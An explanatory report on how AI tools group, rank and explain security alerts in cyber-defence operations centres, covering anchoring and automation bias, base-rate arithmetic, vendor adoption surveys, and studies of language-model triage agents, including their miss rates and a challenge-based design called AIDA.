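# AI-prioritised alerts in cyber defence: how they shape where analysts begin, and the risk of anchoring

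## What does a security analyst do with an alert, and where does AI come in?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates what it finds. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some activity matched a rule or looked unusual. Large organisations receive more alerts than their analysts can read, and software makers now sell products that use artificial intelligence to group, rank and explain alerts and suggest what to do. An analyst using such a product starts her investigation with a chosen alert, a grouping, an explanation and a suggested action, before she has looked at any evidence. The worry is that she will stay too close to this starting point, which is sometimes wrong. Psychologists call this pull of a first value or explanation on later judgement anchoring.

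### From detection to verdict

In an invented case, a finance employee's account signs in to the company's mail system at 02:40 from a country where the company has no office.

Sensors on machines and networks record millions of such events. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with known patterns of attack, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools do similar work on individual laptops and servers. When the sign-in matches a rule, the tool raises an alert. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects alerts and logs in one searchable place, where the new alert joins a queue. Users also report problems to analysts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that 86% of respondents' teams respond to endpoint alerts, 78% to automated SIEM alerts and 77% to user reports.

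A first-tier analyst, usually a junior one, takes the alert from the queue and performs triage, the first decision on whether to close it, investigate it or pass it on. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, sort what she can look at into four kinds of information, in the order in which she should ideally consider them:

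1. Relevance indicators: whether the alert concerns this SOC at all, given the rule that fired and the systems the team protects.
2. Additional alerts: earlier instances of the same alert, and other alerts around the same time.
3. Contextual information: how the machine or account inside the organisation normally behaves. Does this employee travel, or work at night?
4. Attack evidence: what kind of attack it would be, who is behind it, and whether it succeeded. A new rule in the mailbox that forwards invoices to an outside address would count.

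She then gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. If she judges the alert benign, she closes it; otherwise she escalates it, with what she has collected, to a more senior analyst. At the commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, first-tier analysts dismiss false positives, harmless scans and minor policy violations, but also failed attacks on internet-facing machines. They escalate only successful attacks. If they wrongly dismiss an alert, the higher tiers never see it and the attacker gains time.

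Real attacks seldom produce just one alert. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications through a misconfigured database. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the sequence in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The attacker connected at 03:42, downloaded three files two minutes later, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Their timeline contains 1,101 alerts, of which 1,069 concern the same kind of login attempt. None concerns the database connection or the downloads. A person or a program has to judge that the 1,101 alerts belong to one event, which makes them an incident.

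### Why most alerts are harmless and many stay unopened

The same centre's monitoring tool raised 115.6 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Yang and colleagues could link about 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. For example, an organisation may knowingly keep an outdated version of Java for an old system. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that the practitioners they questioned also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst needs knowledge of the organisation that the alert seldom contains.

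These shares come from one nine-person team on an unusually open research network and cover only network alerts, so the mix will differ elsewhere. The definition of an attack matters even more, because counting failed attempts raises the base rate (the share of alerts that are real attacks) from 0.01% to more than 25%.

The alerts that do belong to successful attacks also come in bursts. Only eleven such attacks happened in the four years, and network alerts could not have revealed four of them. An analyst at this SOC could have closed every network alert for weeks without making a mistake.

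*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, cites volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day per SOC and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Estimates of the share left uninvestigated vary widely. They also deserve some suspicion, because the companies that paid for them sell AI tools and benefit from a high figure. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) reports that, in a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 North American practitioners for the company, organisations received 4,330 alerts a day on average and left 63% uninvestigated. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports that a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security put the uninvestigated share at 28%.

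Analysts do seem to be short of time. Prophet's respondents said that an investigation takes about 75 minutes, and more than a quarter of them receive over 500 alerts a day. At that rate, investigating 500 alerts in full would take 625 hours, or about 78 eight-hour shifts. Even after filtering, many alerts can remain. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a working SOC that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025 and still had hundreds for people to investigate after filtering and removing duplicates. More than half of a sample of 596 alerts there were first occurrences, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with.

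### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

In an invented example, a tool sorts 10,000 alerts, 10 of which are real attacks. It catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags about one in a hundred harmless alerts.

| | Tool flags it as malicious | Tool clears it as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 | 9,990 |
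| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool catches, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, here 9 of 109, or about 8%. The tool wrongly flags only 1% of harmless alerts, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the attacks it catches. An analyst who opens the flagged alerts will therefore find no attack about eleven times out of twelve.

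Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the tool flags. Then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If *r* is 90% and *f* is 1%, precision is 91% when one alert in ten is an attack and 8% when one in a thousand is. Precision falls below 1% when one in ten thousand is, the rate Yang and colleagues measured, even though the tool is equally good in all three cases.

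Axelsson worked out this result for intrusion detection. Two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. The arithmetic applies first to the detector that picks alerts out of billions of events, and again to any AI that sorts those alerts.

The tool in the same table looks accurate because it is right on 99% of all alerts, but a tool that cleared every alert would be right on 99.9%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a low workload means little without the miss rate, since a system that dismisses every alert sends nothing to analysts and misses every attack. The tool's benign verdicts are correct 99.99% of the time, yet it still misses one attack in ten. To find that attack, an analyst would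 have to search 9,891 cleared alerts.

### Anchoring and three related errors

Suppose the AI has given the 02:40 sign-in a risk score of 20 out of 100, added the explanation "employee travelling" and suggested closing the alert. In fact, a thief has the password, and the mailbox log shows the new forwarding rule.

- *Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or explanation on later judgement, so that people adjust too little away from it. The analyst reads the mailbox log, which would have led her to a score of 80 had she started cold, and settles on 45.
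- *Automation bias* means following an automated suggestion, or failing to act because the machine made none, without weighing other available evidence. She closes the alert as suggested and leaves the mailbox log unread, one click away.
- *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. After a quiet month she no longer opens any alert that the tool has cleared, although it misses one attack in ten.
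- *Confirmation bias* means seeking or favouring evidence that fits the explanation one already holds. She searches the travel calendar for a trip that would explain the sign-in, and never searches for signs of theft.

Each of these can look the same in the SOC's records, as an attack that someone closed as benign. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the analyst opened and what she would have concluded without the AI. Even without a machine, a colleague's guess can cause anchoring or confirmation bias. An analyst who agrees with the AI is not necessarily showing any of the four, because she may have checked and the AI may be right.

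### Ranking, assisting and investigating alone

AI can do three jobs in this process. Ranking software scores alerts and orders the queue. The analyst still does the investigating, but the order determines which alert she opens first and, when time runs out, which ones she never reaches. An assistant summarises an alert, writes a database query or proposes a next step when she asks, inside the product she is already using. An AI agent investigates alone, gathering the logs and context and delivering a verdict, possibly before any person has opened the alert. Many products combine these jobs, which is one reason adoption figures differ.

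AI of some kind is now common. In Crowley's vendor-sponsored survey, published by the training company SANS in June 2026, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them outside one. The survey has no separate figure for tools that rank alerts. The 79% is at best a rough upper limit on their use, because a team may not think of a score inside a product it bought years ago as AI.

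The research firm Gartner published estimates for the other two jobs in the same month. Assistants had reached 20% to 50% of their potential market and agents 1% to 5%, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Dropzone sells agents, so it had little reason to understate the figure for agents.

Other vendors report far more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* (2026) reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security start-up, in which 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Rapid growth cannot explain the whole gap, because Strike48's figure for May was already many times Gartner's for June. Differing definitions probably explain much of it, since Gartner observes that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants. Who answers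 also matters. In a survey of 500 security workers by Swimlane, also a vendor, 74% of leaders called their organisation's use of AI extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners, according to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*. The leaders and practitioners did not come from the same organisations, so the difference is only suggestive.

These figures suggest that assistants are a common tool in late 2026. Agents are spreading quickly, though nobody has measured well how many teams already used them, and teams that say they have "deployed" agents differ in how much they let them do unsupervised. In the Strike48 poll, only 30% of teams let their agents act with high or full autonomy, and another 23% let them act within set boundaries. The remaining 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Securonix's *Human-Governed AI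 Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026), a vendor's press release, reports fully autonomous use without human approval among 13% of its 250 UK respondents, the lowest share in the four countries surveyed.

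## How do grouping, ranking and suggested actions set the starting point?

Before an analyst opens an incident, a typical product has linked several alerts into it, scored it, placed it in a queue, written a title and summary, and proposed a verdict and an action. The order of these steps varies. In the scheme that Ndichu and colleagues use for their survey, software ranks alerts before linking them, whereas Microsoft's product links alerts first and then ranks the resulting incidents. In both, each step uses only the previous step's output, so an early mistake can reach the analyst without giving her any reason to question it.

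### Five alerts from one intrusion

Suppose the invented 02:40 sign-in is now the start of an intrusion that causes five alerts. A thief has the finance employee's password. He reads her mail, then searches a shared folder and finds a document containing the password of a service account, which is used by programs rather than people. This account runs the nightly backups. He uses it to log in to the payroll server through the company's remote-access gateway and schedules a task that will let him return.

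| Alert | Time | What the tool noticed | Account | System | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:40 | Sign-in from a new country | Finance employee | Mail | Foreign |
| 2 | 02:52 | New rule forwarding invoices to an outside address | Finance employee | Mail | Foreign |
| 3 | 03:05 | 400 files opened in ten minutes | Finance employee | Shared folder | Foreign |
| 4 | 03:31 | Link to a fake login page sent to 30 colleagues | Finance employee | Mail | Foreign |
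| 5 | 03:48 | Command that schedules a new task | Backup service account | Payroll server | Internal |

The software joins alerts 1 to 4 through the employee's account and leaves out alert 5. It titles the incident "compromised mailbox" and suggests resetting her password. Everything on the analyst's screen is accurate, since the thief controls the mailbox and the password needs resetting, but a reset will not remove his task from the payroll server.

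### Linking alerts into an incident

*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how alerts are linked in Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that collects alerts from laptops, mail, cloud services and user accounts. The method compares alerts in pairs and links two from the same organisation if they share at least one of 17 kinds of evidence and happened close enough together. The time limit depends on the evidence: 24 hours for a user account or a device, 8 hours for an internet address, and 72 hours for an email campaign. Alerts linked directly or through other alerts form an incident.

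Alerts 1 to 4 share the employee's account and fall within an hour. Alert 5 comes 17 minutes after alert 4, but timing is not enough to group alerts without shared evidence, and alert 5 has a different account, machine and address. Its only connection to the others is a password inside a document, and none of the five alerts records it. If the thief had reached the server from his foreign address, the shared address could have linked alert 5 to the others.

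A looser rule would have caught alert 5, but also many other alerts. Nearly half of all alerts in Microsoft's product come from detection rules that customers wrote themselves, and some customers' rules produce thousands of alerts a day. If these alerts could link to any others nearby, an organisation's alerts would merge into one enormous incident, which Freitas and Gharib call a "black hole". GraphWeaver therefore links a rule's alerts to those of other rules only if the rule passes several checks, such as raising fewer than 20 alerts a day in the organisation.

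Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of GraphWeaver's links were correct, according to customer feedback and a review of thousands of links by Microsoft's researchers. This figure covers only the links that GraphWeaver made, so a cautious method can score well while leaving many related alerts unlinked. The researchers also search for missed links among the candidates that the filters rejected, but alert 5 would not appear there because a pair must share evidence to become a candidate. The paper lists linking related alerts that share no evidence as an open problem. Another Microsoft program might find alert 5. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that runs in the background and searches live incidents and other records for malicious activity.

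Linking alerts still has a clear benefit. Microsoft argues that some activity looks clearly malicious only when someone connects what several products recorded. An analyst who saw alerts 1 to 4 separately might have dismissed each of them. But the software has decided what counts as part of the event before she looks, and her screen does not show what it narrowly left out.

### Scoring an incident

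A simple score multiplies two quantities:

score = *p* × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the alert or incident is a real attack, and *C* is the loss from missing it. Suppose that all investigations take equally long and always uncover an attack if there is one. An analyst with time for *k* investigations should then open the *k* items with the highest scores. Her expected loss is the sum of *p* × *C* over everything she leaves unopened, which is smallest when she leaves the items with the smallest products.

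In the invented case, suppose the mailbox incident has a *p* of 60% and a *C* of 40, in arbitrary units, which gives a score of 24. Alert 5 has a *p* of only 2%, because backup programs schedule tasks all the time. If the company's asset list marks the payroll server as critical, with a *C* of 300, alert 5 scores 6. If the list wrongly marks it as an ordinary file server, with a *C* of 50, alert 5 scores 1. A routine phishing report with a *p* of 30% and a *C* of 10 scores 3, so whether alert 5 ranks above or below it depends on one entry in the asset list.

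The 2% estimate is also based on alert 5 alone. An analyst who knew that a thief had just opened a document containing the backup account's password would put the probability far higher. The software gave alert 5 a lower score because it didn't link the alert to that event.

Real products often use stand-ins for *p* and *C*. Microsoft says the criteria for its priority score, which runs from 0 to 100, include severity, the importance of the machines involved, the rarity of the alert types and signs of ransomware or state-backed attackers. Ndichu and colleagues found 26 studies of triage and prioritisation, with methods ranging from risk scores to reinforcement learning. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their whole survey offers evidence from a working SOC.

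Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, explain how Microsoft calculates its score. The software breaks an incident into components, such as the rule that fired, the attack technique and any critical machine. It multiplies each component's rarity by a measure of its frequency within the incident, and adds up the results. Rarity is

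log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

where *N* is the number of incidents across customers in the last 30 days and *n* is the number that contain the component. With a million incidents and natural logarithms, a component found in 10,000 of them has a rarity of 4.6, and one found in half of them 0.7. Repetition counts for less and less. In an incident of average length, ten copies of a component add only 2.5 times as much as one copy.

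Rare components are not always urgent, so Microsoft's security researchers can multiply a component's rarity by a factor of 0.1 to 2, mostly to make unimportant components count for less. The software also ignores components not yet in its training data, so a new kind of detection adds nothing to the score until a later daily training run includes it.

This method estimates urgency, not whether an attack is real. Freitas and colleagues treat these as separate questions because a real attack can be minor. An analyst who reads a score of 20 as "probably harmless" has therefore misunderstood it.

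### Learning scores from past decisions

Software can also learn a score from what analysts did with similar alerts. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system of this kind at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' systems on their behalf. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. To do this, it calculates:

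- how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category over the last day, week and month, both at this customer and across all customers
- the same rates for each user, machine or other item named in the alert, of which it keeps the highest
- how often analysts labelled such alerts malicious
- how long ago the category last appeared.

A model made of many small decision trees combines these and a few other features into a score between 0 and 1. The score depends most on the share of past alerts in the same category that the customer investigated. AACT closes alerts that score below a chosen threshold and shows analysts the rest, each with its score and the main reasons for it.

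Suppose the company's servers raised 200 alerts about scheduled tasks last month and analysts investigated 4 of them. Alert 5 then arrives with an investigation rate of 2%. The rate would be the same whether analysts had carefully checked the other 196 or closed them in bulk at the end of a shift, because the model learns from their decisions and not from their reasons. If analysts habitually close such alerts without checking them, the next one gets a low score, which makes them less likely to look closely enough to break the habit.

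Investigations can lead to more investigations in the same way. Once analysts have opened a case on the finance employee, later alerts that name her account score higher, but alerts about the payroll server get no such increase. If a user or machine has had no recent alerts, AACT sets its investigation rate to zero, the same value it would have if analysts had dismissed all its alerts. Other features, such as the number of recent alerts, can help distinguish the two cases.

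In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Sophos, which employs two of the three authors, reports a miss rate of 1.36%. The paper defines this as the share of alerts deserving investigation that AACT wrongly closed (one minus recall), so it is not the share of closed alerts that were dangerous. In the data Sophos used to build the model, analysts had investigated about 13.5% of alerts. If the same share of the live alerts deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 of its 1.9 million closed alerts, or 0.3%. Turcotte and colleagues put the number of wrongly closed alerts at less than one per customer per week.

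To estimate the miss rate, Sophos sends people a sample, spread evenly across categories, of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. It also removes AACT's closures from later training data so that the model does not learn from its own output. These precautions are sensible, but they do not correct errors in the analysts' labels. When AACT wrongly closed an alert, other alerts from the same event still reached an analyst in all but two cases. Turcotte and colleagues traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. The measured miss rate also depends on human judgement. If analysts regularly misjudge some kind of alert, AACT will repeat their mistake, and a reviewer who misjudges such alerts in the same way will mark its decision as correct.

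Freitas and colleagues avoided training their ranking on analysts' decisions because they considered those decisions a sparse and biased signal. Security researchers set the multipliers in their formula, so the score reflects the researchers' assumptions rather than the analysts'.

### Ordering the queue

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a shift, 10 of them from separate real attacks, and the analysts have time to open 60. If the ranking puts 8 of the 10 in the top 60, the other 2 stay unopened however skilled the analysts are. A random order would put only 0.6 of the 10 in the top 60 on average, so the ranking is much better, but it also determines which 940 alerts nobody will read. In the invented case, the alerts about the mailbox are near the top and alert 5 is number 412.

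Older ways of sorting also leave alerts unread, and they probably rank the urgent ones less accurately. Freitas and colleagues had security researchers pick the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing any software's ranking. On average, 9.3 of the top ten incidents in Microsoft's ranking were also in the researchers' top ten. Sorting by severity label matched 5.2 and sorting by arrival time 1.4, hardly better than the 1.0 expected from a random order. Without the multipliers set by security researchers, Microsoft's method matched only 7.9. Since security researchers supplied both the multipliers and the top-ten lists used for comparison, some of the agreement may reflect assumptions that the two groups share.

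Analysts seldom change the order they are given. In 354,403 sessions at 4,266 organisations, users kept Microsoft's default order 97.4% of the time. The default therefore usually determines what they see, although the figure does not show that they worked from the top down, and they may have kept the order because the ranking was good. Microsoft's default filter also hides incidents with the lowest severity label, "informational".

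The order on the screen makes it hard to tell from analysts' behaviour whether the ranking is right. Freitas and colleagues compared incidents that only their method placed in the top ten with incidents that only a severity ranking would have placed there. Analysts viewed alert details 56% more often for the first group. But Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that analysts saw the incidents in Microsoft's order and may have opened the first group simply because it was at the top.

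A ranking can also change what enters the queue. Sophos AI, describing an earlier model that learned from analysts' labels, pointed out that detection rules can be more aggressive when a filter screens their alerts. The rules then catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, so the SOC relies more on the filter to tell the two apart.

### Writing the title and summary

Microsoft's product names incidents using facts such as the number of users and machines affected and the tools that reported the incident. One of Microsoft's examples is "Multi-stage incident on multiple endpoints reported by multiple sources". This name leaves the cause open but gives the analyst little help. A name like "Compromised mailbox" helps the analyst decide where to begin by suggesting an explanation.

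With that title in front of her, she will probably ask:

- How did the thief get the password?
- Where did the forwarding rule send the invoices?
- Which colleagues followed the link?
- Is he still signed in?

These are good questions, and she can answer most of them from the mail and sign-in logs. If the title had been "stolen account used to search company files", she might have asked which files the thief opened, whether any of them contained passwords, and where those passwords work. To find out, she would need the shared folder's access log, the document and the payroll server's login records.

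Alert 3 is the clue that leads there, and the software did include it in the incident. But the 400 opened files have no obvious connection to a mailbox, so a summary written to fit the title may mention them last or leave them out, and an analyst may take them for a side effect. A title can therefore draw attention away from evidence inside the incident as well as outside it. If the software writes the summary only from the four alerts it has linked, the summary may read smoothly but will contain no sign of alert 5.

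### Proposing a verdict and an action

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can suggest a verdict and a containment action for each new incident. Its models train every week on the verdicts and actions that customers' analysts recorded. The possible verdicts are true positive, false positive and "benign positive", which Microsoft uses for informational incidents. The possible actions are containing a user account, isolating a machine and stopping a virtual machine.

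The system also shows up to five similar incidents from the same organisation's last 180 days. An analyst might open these to check the suggested verdict, but they are a weak check because the software chooses them partly for agreeing with it. It first looks for past incidents that triggered the same set of detection rules and carry the same recommended verdict, and turns to incidents with a different recommendation only if it finds fewer than five. An analyst who sees five matching verdicts may mistake them for independent support.

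Microsoft shows a verdict only when the model meets a threshold meant to make its suggestions right 90% of the time. As a result, the system suggested a verdict for 41% of incidents and an action for 62%. Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues acknowledge some bias in the training data, because analysts do not grade every type of incident. The recorded actions are also uneven, so a model trained on them gets far more examples of containing an account than of other actions. On average, 67% of the actions were to contain an account, 23% to isolate a device and under 1% to stop a virtual machine.

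Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues report a test in one region that included 1,149 incidents customers had graded as real attacks. The model labelled 220 of these (19%) as false or benign positives. The researchers call such mistakes rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which were not attacks. The live product uses a stricter threshold than the test did, so customers would not have seen all of these mistakes.

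Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues also report that 89% of users' responses to the suggestions were positive, judging by whether users confirmed or dismissed them. This figure measures acceptance, since a confirmation counts as positive whether the analyst checked the suggestion or confirmed it without reading the logs. The weekly training also uses the verdicts analysts record, so a wrong suggestion that an analyst accepts can become a training label for the next model.

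Microsoft says that in its current product, opening an incident page automatically opens a panel of suggestions beside the evidence, for customers with access to Security Copilot. The panel has cards for triage, containment, further investigation and remediation, each with a reason, and organisations can upload their own guidelines to shape them. Microsoft has since added suggestions from its threat intelligence, partly to cover incidents where the system previously had too little context. The investigation cards could widen an analyst's view if they pointed beyond the incident. But because the panel opens by itself, the analyst may see the suggested verdict before reading any logs.

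In the invented case, the suggested password reset locks the thief out of the mail system if it also ends his open sessions. The analyst deletes the forwarding rule and warns the 30 colleagues. No further alerts arrive from the employee's account, which seems to show that the response worked, but the same would be true if the thief had reached the payroll server.

### Unseen alerts and framed alerts

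The preparation can cause a missed attack in two separate ways. An alert that ranks too low stays unseen. An alert that the analyst does open arrives framed, with a grouping and an explanation that may lead her to the wrong conclusion. The chance of catching an attack is a product:

P(caught) = P(opened) × P(recognised, if opened)

In the queue of 1,000 alerts, analysts opened 8 of the 10 real attacks. If they recognise 90% of the attacks they open, they catch 72% of all attacks. A misleading explanation that lowers recognition to 75% reduces that share to 60%, and a helpful one that raises recognition to 95% increases it to 76%. No explanation can raise it above 80%, because two of the attacks are among the 940 unopened alerts.

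The two effects also require different evidence. Someone has to open a sample of the alerts that nobody would otherwise read, as Sophos does, to find unseen attacks. Measuring framing requires giving comparable analysts the same alerts with and without the explanation. A SOC's ordinary records may not show either effect. The mailbox incident is recorded as a real attack that the AI identified correctly and the analyst resolved quickly, and alert 5 as another unopened backup alert.

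The way one alert is framed can also keep an analyst from seeing another. If the analyst had followed the 400 opened files to the document with the password, she would have searched for recent activity by the backup account. That search would have brought up alert 5, even though it was at position 412.

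## How often is the AI's first assessment wrong, and in what ways?

A suggested verdict or explanation can mislead an analyst only when it is wrong or incomplete. In the larger tests of 2026, AI agents missed between 3% and 70% of attack alerts, while Sophos reports a miss rate of 1.36% for AACT. All the systems below use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their results differ partly because the model receives the relevant evidence in some tests and has to search for it in others.

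### When the AI is handed the evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models 100 network alerts, half of them real attacks, each with a recording of the traffic that caused it. GPT-5 judged 98% correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. In longer investigations of 25 incidents, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the questions correctly on average, but got every question right in only eight of them. An early wrong answer often made later answers wrong too, so an explanation can be mostly accurate and still be wrong on an important point.

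Models can also mistake harmless activity for an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models the system logs from around an event. In the triage task on logs from a public dataset, every model caught all five attacks, but they also flagged 8% to 80% of the harmless stretches of log, depending on the model. Across the tasks, at least four models agreed on 19 false alarms, and in 18 of these they relied heavily on names. For example, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" looked like an attempt to destroy evidence. An analyst who knew her colleagues had set up the task could have dismissed the alarm.

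### When the AI has to search

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* comes closer to real triage, because the AI received only an alert and had to decide what to look for. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 harmless. They then tested five common ways of organising an investigation, all with the same model, GPT-4.1:

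- *Direct-Prompt* makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- *ReAct* makes up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the previous result.
- *Self-Consistency* runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- *Self-Refine* investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- *Chain-of-Verification* investigates, writes itself checking questions, answers them and revises its verdict.

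Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency missed 122 and Chain-of-Verification missed 158 (70.2%), although Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt. The errors were mostly attacks dismissed as harmless. Direct-Prompt's scores imply only about one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts. Anand and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The two studies used different models and logs, so the need to search may not be the only reason for the difference.

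Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts at the review stage, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. A note that the AI has "double-checked" a verdict should therefore reassure an analyst only if the check brought in new evidence.

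These miss rates need careful interpretation. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. All 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign, and 220 of them concerned two kinds of web scanning, in which an intruder probes a site for hidden pages or weaknesses. One alert may be enough to reveal the campaign, so missing 91 alerts does not mean missing 91 attacks. Some of the misses might have been correct decisions at the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, where analysts deliberately close alerts about harmless scans.

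### How a missing log becomes a benign verdict

The AI was far more likely to dismiss an attack alert when none of its searches returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in that case, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Suppose an AI agent investigates alert 5 from the invented intrusion, the scheduled task on the payroll server:

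1. The agent searches the SIEM for recent logins by the backup account.
2. The thief came in through the remote-access gateway, but a fault has kept the gateway's logs out of the SIEM since midnight. The search returns nothing.
3. The agent takes this to mean that nobody logged in remotely.
4. It searches for other alerts on the payroll server and finds none, because no other rule fired there. It counts this as a second sign that all is well.
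5. It closes the alert with the explanation "routine backup task, no suspicious activity found".

An analyst who reads that explanation cannot tell that the gateway's logs were missing. *SherAgent* lists failed collection, overzealous filtering, tools that record too little detail and attackers who remove their traces as reasons logs can be missing. The agent may also have searched for the wrong account or hour.

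How much an empty search should count depends on how likely the logs were to show the attack. Write *p* for the probability of an attack before the search and *c* for the chance that the search would find a trace if there had been one. If harmless activity never leaves such a trace, then after an empty search

P(attack) = *p* × (1 − *c*) / (*p* × (1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the logs are nearly complete and *c* is 95%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If *c* is 30%, it falls only to about 7%. If the logs never reached the SIEM, *c* is zero and the probability stays at 10%.

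In the study, finding no records seems to have been almost useless as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 1,148 dismissals, and 211 of these (18.4%) were of attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. The other 937 dismissals were correct simply because most alerts are harmless.

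The other 391 of the 602 misses came from investigations that did find records, so empty searches explain only some of the misses. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. But on the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers (85 and 79 respectively). ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

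*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a triage system that can answer "uncertain" and recommend further investigation, whereas the five approaches above had to either escalate or dismiss. But models may not use this option when they should. *SecLog-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out from logs how far an attack has progressed, found that they do not reliably withhold judgement when the evidence is insufficient.

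### What AIDA's challenge step does

The researchers who tested the five approaches then built a system called AIDA. It divides an investigation among three roles, each played by a language model with its own instructions:

1. The *Strategist* chooses up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
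3. The *Adversary* receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are really in the records. It objects if other evidence contradicts the verdict or if some specific missing information could change it.
4. The *Judge* weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

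The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently thorough investigation, so a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail system seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with a stated confidence of 95%. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed and that all seven came from one address inside the organisation, as would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

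AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier approaches had missed. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with between 8.5% and 14.0% for the earlier approaches, almost entirely because it caught more attacks. Its scores imply 12 false alarms.

The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time removing a false alarm, so the Strategist's first verdict, rather than the challenge step, must account for the extra attacks caught. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system, but raised about five false alarms instead of one. Removing only the Adversary made no statistically clear difference. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round of searches.

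The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the improvement. They state that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, that finding no related events is not evidence of safety, and that for scanning, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suits the test very well, because nearly all the attack alerts concerned scanning and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

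With the same instructions, AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts on a second recording that contained a wider range of attacks. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge both accepted the verdict. In the main test, AIDA missed one of the two alerts in which the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine, which is usually far more serious than a scan. Two alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a low overall miss rate can hide poor results on rare and dangerous events.

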